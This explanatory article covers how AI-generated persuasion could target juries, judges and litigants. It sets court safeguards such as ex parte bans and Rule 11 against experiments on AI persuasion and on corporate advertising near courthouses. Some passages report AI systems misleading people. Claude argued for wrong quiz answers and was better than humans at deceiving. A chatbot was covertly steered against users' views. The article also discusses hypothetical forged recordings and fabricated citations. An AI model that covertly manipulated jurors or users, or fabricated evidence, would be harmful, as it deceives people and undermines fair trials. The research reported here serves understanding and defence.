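# AI-scaled persuasion aimed at courts, juries and legal processes

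## How do courts limit outside persuasion, and what does AI change?

AI-scaled persuasion in legal processes is the use of artificial intelligence to produce large quantities of arguments, messages, images or video to influence the outcome of a court case. It can be aimed at jurors, at judges and their staff, and at the opposing party, who may settle before a ruling. Generative AI, which is software that creates text, images, sound and video on request, has made such material cheap to make. Lawyers and litigants already use it to draft court documents, and the same tools can write thousands of differently worded letters or fake a recording.

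Courts depend on persuasion, and the law restricts where it happens and who may do it. A well-known American statement of this principle appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966). After months of hostile newspaper coverage, an Ohio jury had convicted Sam Sheppard, a doctor, of murdering his wife. The Court ordered the state to retry him or release him. Quoting a 1907 opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, it wrote that the outcome of a case should rest on "evidence and argument in open court" and on no outside influence, "whether of private talk or public print". Civil courts work on the same theory, but in a civil case there is also an opponent to persuade, who can pay to settle.

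### One civil case, from complaint to verdict

Suppose a woman in Ohio sues a space heater manufacturer from another state over a fire that injured her. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, describes how such a case proceeds. She files a complaint, which states what the company did wrong and what she wants the court to order. The company generally has 21 days to answer. A federal court can hear the case because the two sides come from different states and she claims more than $75,000.

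A complaint is itself an attempt to persuade, and whoever files it must vouch for it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant who has no lawyer, to sign every document filed with the court. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law and has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or running up its costs. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a case about an earlier version of the rule, the U.S. Supreme Court applied an objective standard, so sincerity does not excuse a signer who failed to check. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature commits them to.

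Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour under the rules of professional ethics. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* is typical. Lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court or offer evidence they know to be false, and they must correct an important false statement already made. They must even disclose binding legal authority that hurts their client if the opponent has missed it.

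Until a trial starts, the person to persuade is the judge. The company may ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. After discovery, either side may seek summary judgment, a ruling that the case needs no trial because no factual dispute remains. A judge can decide such requests on the written briefs alone. Law clerks, the lawyers who research and draft for a judge, also read the briefs. Some courts employ other staff too. At the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, staff attorneys prepare memoranda in cases that the judges decide without oral argument, according to *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (Duncan, 2017), a paper by one of that court's judges.

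The ban on ex parte communication protects judges and their staff from attempts to influence them without the other side's knowledge. Under the Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019), a judge should not "initiate, permit, or consider" such contact, whether from a lawyer in the case, a law professor or a stranger, and should make reasonable efforts to see that law clerks comply. A judge who receives such a message anyway should promptly tell the parties what it was about and let them respond. Duncan describes how a lawyer involved in a case she had just heard offered her law clerk a folder of research. The clerk refused it, and the court wrote to the parties to tell them what had happened.

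Most cases end before trial. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows that federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in fiscal 2025. Only 1,681 of them, or 0.4 per cent, reached a trial, and juries sat in 1,182. In 1990 the share reaching trial was 4.3 per cent. Some of the rest ended with a judge's ruling and others with a settlement, which the parties can agree at any point, even while a jury is deliberating. A persuasion campaign can therefore also target the heater company's managers and insurers. They weigh what a jury might award, what the defence will cost and how the publicity will affect sales, and the court has little control over what they read about any of these. A campaign to turn local opinion against the company could influence a settlement without changing any juror's mind, as long as the company believed the campaign had worked.

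If the case goes to trial, either side can usually insist on a jury. The court summons people from the jury pool, the people in its area who may be called for jury service. They then go through voir dire, questioning meant to remove people who cannot be impartial. In federal civil cases, *Rule 47* lets the judge ask the questions or leave them to the lawyers. A lawyer can challenge a prospective juror "for cause", by pointing to a bias or a tie to one side, and also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, which normally need no explanation. Kistler explains in *Twitter Taint* that having heard of a case does not disqualify anyone. The person must hold an opinion too fixed to set aside, and the judge often has little evidence of this beyond the person's own word. If pretrial publicity, meaning anything the public sees about a case before trial that is not evidence in it, has saturated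 a district, the judge can move the trial elsewhere (a change of venue) or postpone it until attention fades.

Sitting jurors should learn about the fire only from the record, the evidence and argument formally before the court, which the other side can see and answer. To get a video or an email into the record, a party must, among other things, authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) traces this requirement through emails, texts and social media posts. The standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could accept the item as genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. To keep everything else out, the judge tells jurors not to read about the case or discuss it, and occasionally sequesters them, housing them together, away from the news,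 until they finish. At the end, a jury of six to twelve people decides whether the woman's account is more likely true than not.

### Cost, attribution and visibility

These safeguards work best when outside persuasion is expensive, traceable to a person, and visible to others. Sheppard's 1954 trial met those conditions better than a trial in 2026 would, yet the Supreme Court later found that he had not received a fair trial.

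AI reduces the work needed to write to jurors individually. Less than a month before the trial, Cleveland's three newspapers printed the names and addresses of 75 prospective jurors. The U.S. Supreme Court found that all of them then received anonymous letters and telephone calls. People had to write those letters and make those calls themselves, whereas a language model can write 75 letters in minutes, each tailored to what its recipient has posted online.

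Judges are also easy to write to. Duncan recounts that in 2017 an advocacy group sent thousands of emails to each judge of the Fourth Circuit, urging them to reinstate President Trump's order limiting travel from several countries. Many messages got through before the court's technicians built a filter, and the clerk of court notified the parties. This happened well before today's language models existed. When the messages in a mass mailing resemble one another, they are easier to filter, and the clerk can describe them to the parties in a sentence. AI can vary the argument, tone and apparent author of each letter, which would make thousands of them much harder to recognise as one campaign.

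The time it takes to write a brief also limits the volume of legitimate filings. If a lawyer needs two days for each one, judges and opponents can keep up. The low bar for authenticating evidence is likewise easier to defend when a convincing forgery takes skill. During Sheppard's trial in 1954, a newspaper "doctored" a front-page photograph of the victim's bloodstained pillow to bring out the supposed imprint of a surgical instrument. A litigant at home can now make synthetic media (video, audio or images that AI has generated or altered) by typing a request.

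Attribution matters because a court can give orders only to people it can identify and reach. The judge in Sheppard's trial thought he could not control the coverage because he could not restrain the press. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because many of the prejudicial stories came from police officers, the coroner, the lawyers and the witnesses, all of whom he could have forbidden to make such statements. American judges depend on restricting sources in this way because they have so little power over publishers. Kistler notes that since *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) any order restraining the press must survive strict constitutional review. Rule 11 likewise depends on someone having signed a filing, and the duty of candour binds only lawyers. If anonymous accounts post AI-generated videos about the heater company, the judge has nobody to summon, even if one of the parties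 secretly paid for them.

The loss of visibility may be the hardest problem to fix. Sheppard's lawyers could show what the city had been reading because the record held five volumes of clippings from its newspapers. Kistler reports that the defence in *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), another murder case, gave the trial judge 47 articles. Judges can use such a file to decide whether to move or delay a trial, and lawyers can use it to plan their voir dire questions.

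*The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22* (2026), an essay on social media and jury selection, argues that personalised feeds have undermined this method. Under *Skilling v. United States* (2010), courts judge whether publicity calls for a change of venue by looking at the size and character of the community, the nature of the publicity and the time that has passed since. All three factors rest on the assumption that publicity stays in one region and fades. A viral video does neither, so "moving the trial does not avoid the algorithm", as the essay puts it. The argument concerns TikTok and a handful of notorious criminal prosecutions, so it has little bearing on an ordinary dispute over a heater, which would not appear in feeds unless somebody paid to put it there. Generative AI makes such paid placement easier to do and harder to detect. A lawyer can at least look for existing videos that a feed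 might show, but once a sender can make a different version for each viewer, a file of collected coverage will not show what any one juror saw.

Sequestration is the safeguard least exposed to AI-scaled persuasion, because it shuts out all outside material, regardless of its source or volume. But it begins only after jury selection, burdens jurors heavily, and depends on supervision. During deliberations, Sheppard's jurors phoned home every day from the bailiffs' rooms, where the bailiffs could hear only one end of the conversation.

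### Honest advocacy, careless falsehood and manipulation

Discussions of AI in the courts often group together conduct that calls for different responses. Suppose the injured woman cannot afford a lawyer and conducts her case alone, as a self-represented litigant. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the court will waive the filing fee if she cannot pay it, but she must still write her complaint and answer any motion for summary judgment. A language model can draft both documents. If her facts are true and she has checked the law, this is honest advocacy made cheaper. She has signed the filing, the company can reply to it, and the rules are meant to allow it. Many such filings could still overload a court, though some would be sound claims that people without lawyers would otherwise not have made.

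Suppose the draft relies on a judgment that does not exist, and she files it without looking the judgment up. Her filing contains a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a source that does not exist or does not say what she claims. Although she did not mean to deceive anyone, Rule 11 still applies because she signed without a reasonable inquiry. The court may impose a sanction, a penalty for misconduct in the case. A lawyer who made the same mistake would not at first have broken the candour rule, which forbids *knowing* falsehoods, but would break it by leaving the citation in place after learning the truth.

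Deliberate manipulation is often concealed. A party might submit a synthetic recording of the company's engineer admitting the fault, or pay for covert messages to the jury pool. Even accurate reports of earlier heater fires, sent privately to a sitting juror, would deprive the company of any chance to answer them. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in Sheppard's case, citing its earlier view that outside material can do more harm than the same material in evidence because protective procedures don't temper its effect.

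A remedy for one of these problems can miss another or burden the wrong people. Stricter duties on those who sign filings should reduce careless false statements, but they do nothing about campaigners who never sign anything. A cap on the number or length of filings would give overloaded judges less to read, but it would also restrict honest litigants who have no lawyer.

### Courts without civil juries

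Few countries use civil juries as widely as the United States. England and Wales keep them for a few kinds of claim, such as malicious prosecution and false imprisonment. In Germany and France, judges decide civil disputes without a jury. In a German case about a faulty heater, a campaign aimed at local residents would reach no jurors, and the court would not need voir dire or sequestration. Persuasion could still sway the judge or the opposing party. Continental civil procedure also relies heavily on written submissions, so large volumes of generated argument or invented precedents would enter the material on which judges mostly base their decisions.

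English juries sit mostly in criminal trials, where judges have more power to limit publicity than American judges do. Kistler points to their control over the press through contempt of court, the power to punish conduct that interferes with proceedings. But to use that power, a judge must know who published the material and have some way to reach them.

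## How persuasive is AI, and would it work on jurors and judges?

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a language model that argues for one side, and then rate the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between them and people who had no such conversation. These experiments test AI on willing listeners with no opponent arguing back. Jurors and judges hear from both sides, and the law limits what they may consider.

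### Facts, volume and accuracy

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9.

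The biggest gains came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from general text, which raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. One method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time. Anyone who wanted a persuasive chatbot for a lawsuit could therefore build one without a large AI company's permission or safeguards.

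The instructions given to the model also increased its persuasiveness, by up to 27 per cent. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average and never more than one point.

Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model they instructed to fabricate made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, and in a lawsuit somebody has to check each claim.

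A second team with several of the same members compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally, using text conversations about British policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group of people until the researchers slowed it down.

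| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching on the AI that beat them | About 16 hours of paid research in all | 4.1 |
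| The 43 coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | As above | 0.0 |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

Courts already limit the length of briefs and the time each side has to speak, and they give the opponent days or weeks to reply. Inside the record, AI may therefore add little to what a very good advocate could do, although it offers that skill to people who could never afford such an advocate. These limits do not apply to a campaign outside the record.

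The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Talking with AI also changed behaviour. People who did so gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity brought in 7 pence more.

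When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, around 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. The effect of a conversation a year before trial would probably have worn off by jury selection, but if the conversation took place during a two-week trial, its effect would have little time to fade.

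### Questions with a right answer

Jurors mostly decide whether something happened, so a verdict is more like a quiz answer than a policy opinion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

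People working alone got 70 per cent right. Claude raised that to 82 per cent when it argued for the truth and cut it to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders moved accuracy to 78 and 62 per cent, so Claude's advantage over them was larger for deception than for truth. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had no clear overall advantage over human persuaders but was also better at misleading.

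Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. Quiz takers who confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed it less often afterwards. Jurors could learn to distrust an unreliable advocate in the same way if they know the same advocate is speaking each time. They would have no track record to judge if a covert campaign changed its apparent author with every message.

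### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In both of those research programmes, people had agreed to talk. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to discuss the subject. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

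The open conversation moved support for a specific proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, but had a small detectable effect on a broader measure of opinion.

The gap had two causes. The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic discussion. When it did have a chance, it could mention the topic only briefly. Its sentences on basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. Even the users who received the message changed their views far less than people in the open conversation. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

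Lawsuits come up in conversation much less often than jobs or money. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour the manufacturer in the space heater case, the chatbot would almost never have a natural opening to mention the fire unless a juror asked about the case. That juror would be breaking the judge's order not to do research, and the exchange would be closer to the open conversation that moved people by 21 points.

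### From a one-sided chat to a trial

The main difference between trials and these experiments is that in a trial the other side argues back. Research on supervising AI provides a rough test of how much that helps. In these studies, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. A comparison group hears from a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

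In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judged factual claims about COVID-19. Hearing both sides raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while a single AI adviser left it at about 60. The adviser did most harm when it argued against people who had started with the right answer, only 49 per cent of whom kept it.

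Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with stronger models, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which they asked people about little-known scientific developments. Those who read a debate improved from 41 to 58 per cent. Those who consulted one adviser slipped from 51 to 49 per cent, a change too small to be meaningful. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, which makes the two results harder to compare.

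Earlier results were mixed. Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were also more accurate after a debate than after one-sided advice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), however, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after an AI debate and 80 per cent after consulting a single AI adviser. The models of that time argued badly for wrong answers, so a dishonest AI adviser did little damage. When humans argued instead, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consulting a single adviser. An opponent becomes more valuable as models get better at defending false positions.

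These findings support the theory behind the ban on ex parte communication. An AI-written brief that the other side can answer resembles the debate condition, while a private message to a juror resembles the lone adviser, which misleads people most. Debate only partly solves the problem, since people still gave the wrong answer 30 to 42 per cent of the time after hearing both sides.

Deliberation may correct fewer errors than courts hope. Carro and colleagues put people who had read a debate into groups of two to four to discuss it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. A separate analysis combined people's individual answers without discussion, giving more weight to confident ones, and reached 65 per cent. Real jurors have seen the witnesses and may deliberate for days, so a short online chat provides little evidence about them. But nothing in the results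 suggests that discussion reliably removes an error that several jurors share.

The experiments leave out other parts of a trial. No judge told the participants to disregard what they had heard elsewhere, and they had no burden of proof to apply. A ten-point shift in opinion also would not necessarily shift verdicts by the same amount. It would change nothing if the evidence about the heater were lopsided, but it could matter a great deal in a close case. Because a federal civil jury must normally be unanimous, a campaign that reached one juror might be enough to prevent a verdict, though not to win one.

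Format also matters, because jurors cannot question a closing speech and a judge cannot question a brief while reading it. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested standalone written messages of 200 words. Chatting with the same models was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, which implies the written messages moved people by about 7 points. That figure is a better guide to AI-written argument in court than the conversational results, which are more relevant to a chatbot that a juror consults at home.

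Few experiments have tested AI-written legal arguments on mock jurors or judges. In *Large language models in cryptocurrency securities cases*, mock jurors read complaints based on real lawsuits, some written by lawyers and some by ChatGPT. There was no statistically significant link between their decisions and who wrote the complaint. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT and lawyers are equally skilled, because a complaint gives only one side's story and a real jury would not decide from it alone. The study also used a version of ChatGPT from just after its 2022 release, and later models are far better.

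David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 political study, told Temple Law School that his team had not tested its findings in a courtroom. But he saw "every reason to expect" that facts would persuade there too, because they work best on people who are paying attention. Jurors usually pay attention, but they also hear the other side's facts.

Even lawyers find it hard to say which argument would work. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written arguments, each pair arguing the same side of the same dispute, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. An advocate can therefore produce many versions of an argument much more easily than anyone can identify the best one.

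### How far do judges follow irrelevant facts?

Legal training and the usual requirement to give reasons might help judges resist persuasion that has nothing to do with the law. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this in 2016 with 31 American federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the study's design.

Each judge decided an appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution from the former Yugoslavia, in which a senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether a person who aids a crime is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at that crime. The judges received the trial court's decision, a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the governing statute and one earlier appeal decision.

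Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question, so a judge who followed the law strictly would have responded only to the precedent.

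On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. In a study published in 2024, Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with law students, who followed the precedent more closely and were less affected by sympathy. Experience on the bench may make judges more willing to depart from a rule when they think the result is unjust.

The experiment had 31 judges and four versions of the case, so only about eight judges decided each version. The defendants differed in both nationality and remorse, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. American judges may also be less careful than usual when they are deciding an unfamiliar point of international law and nobody's liberty is at stake.

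The details about the defendant appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs. Lawyers write those documents and choose which true but legally irrelevant details to include, so they could influence judges through that choice. Having briefs from both sides did not cancel the effect. But Spamann and Klöhn changed the facts about the defendant and did not test the quality of the writing. Their result shows that judges can respond to more than the law, but it does not show how far a skilled writer, human or AI, could exploit that.

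### Tailoring an argument to one judge or jury

A lawyer who wants to tailor an argument to a particular judge needs to know what persuades that judge. Litigants often know their judge's name months before an important ruling, and published opinions provide a large sample of the judge's reasoning. Commercial services already sell statistics on how often individual American judges grant a given type of motion and which precedents they cite. A language model can read all of a judge's opinions and rewrite a brief to suit that judge. Lawyers have long done the same using memory and courthouse gossip. American court rules generally do not forbid this as long as the brief is accurate and the other side receives it.

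A 2019 French justice reform prohibits anyone from reusing the names of judges in published decisions to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. Violations can bring up to five years in prison. Lawyers may still study how courts in general treat a type of claim. The ban makes it harder to pressure individual judges or shop for a friendly one, but also harder for outsiders to discover that a judge consistently favours one kind of litigant.

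It is unclear whether profiling helps lawyers win cases. The closest experimental evidence is the small gain from personalisation in the 2025 political study, where the models knew people's initial views, their reasons and, in some versions, basic facts such as age and party. Twenty years of a judge's opinions contain far more information, so tailoring might work better on judges than on survey participants, but none of these researchers tested that. Comparing the win rates of firms that do and don't buy analytics would not be enough to show that profiling works, because firms that buy them tend to have richer clients, more experienced lawyers and more freedom to turn down weak cases.

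Jurors are harder to profile individually, since their names may become available only shortly before selection. Lawyers have instead tested arguments on mock juries, groups of people paid to hear a shortened version of the case. AI can simulate such a group at almost no cost. A lawyer could try hundreds of opening statements on simulated jurors of different ages and politics, then use the most successful one in court.

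*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) proposes this use. Its test set, JuryBench, combines controversial criminal cases with varied juror profiles and emotional statements by the defendant. The simulated jurors showed some patterns also found in research on people. Their early impressions persisted, and a defendant's statement could help or backfire. But the simulation ends before the jurors talk to one another, so it cannot predict how a group would reach a verdict.

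Other attempts show that such simulations can be unreliable. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) describes models that refused the task and others that invented implausible jurors. At a mock trial that UNC School of Law held in October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a teenager in a fictional robbery case. The case was based on a real one in which a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. One disagreement cannot show which verdict was right, and the comparison was with a judge, not a human jury. But a defence lawyer who had relied on the simulation would have gone to court overconfident.

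A lawyer who refines an argument by testing it on simulated jurors may also end up with one that appeals mainly to language models. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models acting as judges appeared to respond to features that the two law graduates did not consider important. The 2025 political study avoided this problem by training its method for choosing among draft replies on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, whose opinions the researchers measured before and after. Ordinary litigants have no comparable record of how jurors react to different versions of the same case.

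## Can a party aim advertising at the people who may become its jurors?

A company facing a jury trial can reach its future jurors, without knowing their names, by advertising in the area they will be drawn from. American companies appear to have done this long before generative AI. The main evidence is Cohen and Gurun's *Buying the Verdict* (2024), a study of what large listed companies spend on local advertising after a lawsuit.

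### Local advertising after a lawsuit

Cohen and Gurun collected about 13,300 federal cases from 1995 to 2014 involving large listed companies. They matched each case to the company's spending on local television, radio, billboard and newspaper advertising in the courthouse's media market, the area that receives the same local stations. They then compared the company's spending there in the year after the suit with its usual spending in that market, adjusting for changes that affected every company in a given year.

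Companies raised their local advertising by about 23 per cent after being sued. Among those that had not been advertising in a market, the chance of starting rose from about 2 per cent to 28 per cent.

Several placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, tie the increase to the lawsuit. A sued company's advertising did not rise in markets where it spent a similar amount but faced no suit. The researchers also found no rise when they pretended that each suit had begun four years earlier. Suits against other companies in the same industry or headquartered in the same state made no difference. Spending was back to normal within three years of the suit, when most cases had ended.

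Cohen and Gurun give several reasons to doubt that companies advertise after a lawsuit to repair their reputation with customers rather than to reach jurors. Advertising rose by about 29 per cent after patent suits, which few customers follow and which almost always go to a jury if they reach trial. Companies that brought suits also increased their advertising, by about 32 per cent, although nobody had accused them of anything. Companies that sell only to other businesses were more likely than consumer brands to start advertising in a market after a suit there.

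The evidence is weaker for Cohen and Gurun's claim that companies concentrated the increase on jury trials. They compared patent suits with tort suits (claims for injury or other harm), which they say judges mostly decide, rather than directly comparing jury trials with trials before a judge. The increase after tort suits was about 8 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, but the margins of error for the two kinds of suit overlap. The injured woman's claim against the heater manufacturer is a tort suit, so these results give little reason to expect a surge of advertising in an ordinary case like hers.

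The evidence on viewers' ages has a similar gap. Television advertising rose more in markets where people aged 50 to 54, close to the average age of a juror, watched a lot of television, and less in markets where children aged two to five watched a lot. But young children are neither jurors nor customers, so the comparison cannot distinguish advertising aimed at jurors from advertising aimed at buyers.

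### Does the advertising win cases?

Cohen and Gurun also found that a $183,000 increase in advertising was associated with a "roughly 21% increase in winning odds". For a company with a 50 per cent chance of winning, that phrase could mean three different things.

| Meaning of "21%" | Calculation | New chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Odds 21 per cent better | 1 to 1 becomes 1.21 to 1 | 55 per cent |
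| Probability 21 per cent higher | 50 × 1.21 | 60.5 per cent |
| 21 percentage points | 50 + 21 | 71 per cent |

The paper's tables suggest that the effect is in percentage points. The model's outcome is 1 if the defendant won and 0 if it lost, so the coefficients are changes in probability, not odds. The coefficient on the defendant's advertising is 0.018. If spending enters the model as a natural logarithm, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the effect is 0.018 × ln(183,000) ≈ 0.22, or about 22 points. Cohen and Gurun also estimate the benefit at roughly $1 million when $5 million to $6 million is at stake, which fits percentage points.

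On this reading, the 21 points are the difference between a company that spends $183,000 and one that spends almost nothing. A company that already advertises and doubles its budget would gain only 0.018 × ln(2), a little over one point. The 21-point figure therefore depends heavily on how companies that advertise near a courthouse differ from those that don't. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and Gurun (2018) linked $870,000 of advertising to a gain of only 6 percentage points. The coefficients in the two versions are similar, so the gap comes mainly from how the researchers converted them into dollars.

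Cohen and Gurun call this part of their evidence "suggestive", mainly because they could not see settlements. Their published outcome analysis covers at most 607 judgments out of some 13,300 cases. If companies with large advertising budgets also tend to settle their weak cases, the cases left for judgment would be their strong ones, and they would win more often even if no juror had noticed an advertisement. The analysis could also understate the effect of advertising, because it would miss the main benefit if advertising frightened opponents into cheap settlements.

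The judgments can also include rulings by judges, whom local television is less likely to sway. The spending analysis compares each company with itself over time, but the outcome analysis does not, so its results may reflect richer companies both advertising more and hiring better lawyers. The study is good evidence that companies change their advertising when they face a lawsuit, but it cannot show how much that advertising affects verdicts.

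### Campaigns near the courthouse

Cohen and Gurun's main example is Samsung, the company that patent owners sued most often in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Samsung sponsored the winter festival in Marshall, a small town where that court sits, offered scholarships to local high-school students, and paid for an ice rink directly outside the courthouse. It cut this spending sharply after a 2017 Supreme Court decision limited where patent owners could sue. The timing suggests that the lawsuits motivated the spending, though nobody knows whether the rink affected a verdict.

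Plaintiffs' lawyers have used similar methods. In 2002, while pharmacists were suing Wal-Mart over overtime pay in Trinidad, Colorado, their law firm ran two television commercials there about the Ludlow Massacre. In that 1914 attack, troops fired on striking miners just outside the town and burned the tents where their families were hiding. Trager, Moriarty and Duncan point out in *Selling Influence* that the commercials mentioned neither Wal-Mart nor the pharmacists. But the lawyers appeared on screen urging residents to "never forget" their duty to defend workers, and one commercial ended outside the courthouse where the case was due to be tried. The judge found that the advertising had tainted the jury pool and granted Wal-Mart a change of venue.

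Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a California couple, sued Monsanto, claiming that its weed killer Roundup had given them cancer. In 2019 their lawyers told the judge that Monsanto was sending pop-up ads about Roundup's safety to people in the building where the trial was taking place. They accused it of geofencing, in which an advertiser draws a virtual boundary on a map and pays to reach the phones inside it. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, replied that its advertising was national and did not single out the area, according to ABA Journal's *Judge refuses to block maker of Roundup weed killer from geofencing*.

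Courthouse News reports that Monsanto also complained about advertising. Its lawyers counted 2,187 anti-Roundup advertisements on local television and radio in the four months before the trial, and accused plaintiffs' law firms of an advertising "blitz". The Pilliods' lawyers asked the judge, Winifred Smith, to ban the phone advertisements within a quarter of a mile of the courthouse. She refused, finding them not "materially different from carrying signs outside a courthouse".

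The comparison is incomplete because everyone who walks past a sign can read it, including the judge and the other side's lawyers, while a phone advertisement appears only on the recipient's screen. The Pilliods' lawyers could find out about these advertisements because a boundary around a building covers everyone inside. They would have been much less likely to notice a campaign aimed at, say, retired gardeners across the county.

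Heavy spending on advertising does not guarantee a win at trial. Meta, the owner of Instagram, faced a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 over claims that it had designed its products to addict young people. According to The Star's *Meta ran thousands of TV ads ahead of teen addiction trial* (2026), its commercials about teenagers' safety aired more than 3,500 times in the months before the trial. The head of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called the campaign an attempt to sway potential jurors and politicians. Meta said it had advertised its accounts for teenagers since launching them in 2024. The jury found against Meta and Google and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026).

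### What AI adds

No AI-run campaign aimed at a jury pool appears to be on the public record. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a well-designed campaign would be hard to notice.

In the closest recent case, residents of Morton County, North Dakota, received by post in October 2024 what looked like a local newspaper, *Central ND News*. It criticised protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline and praised the pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, whose lawsuit against the environmental group Greenpeace was about to go before a jury in that county. In its motion, Greenpeace (2024) noted that the protests were more than eight years old and that the paper did not seem to have covered them before 2024. The mailing also promoted Republican campaign themes shortly before an election, according to Floodlight's *'Weird' newspaper shows up in North Dakota mailboxes attacking Dakota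 Access protests*, so jurors may not have been its only target.

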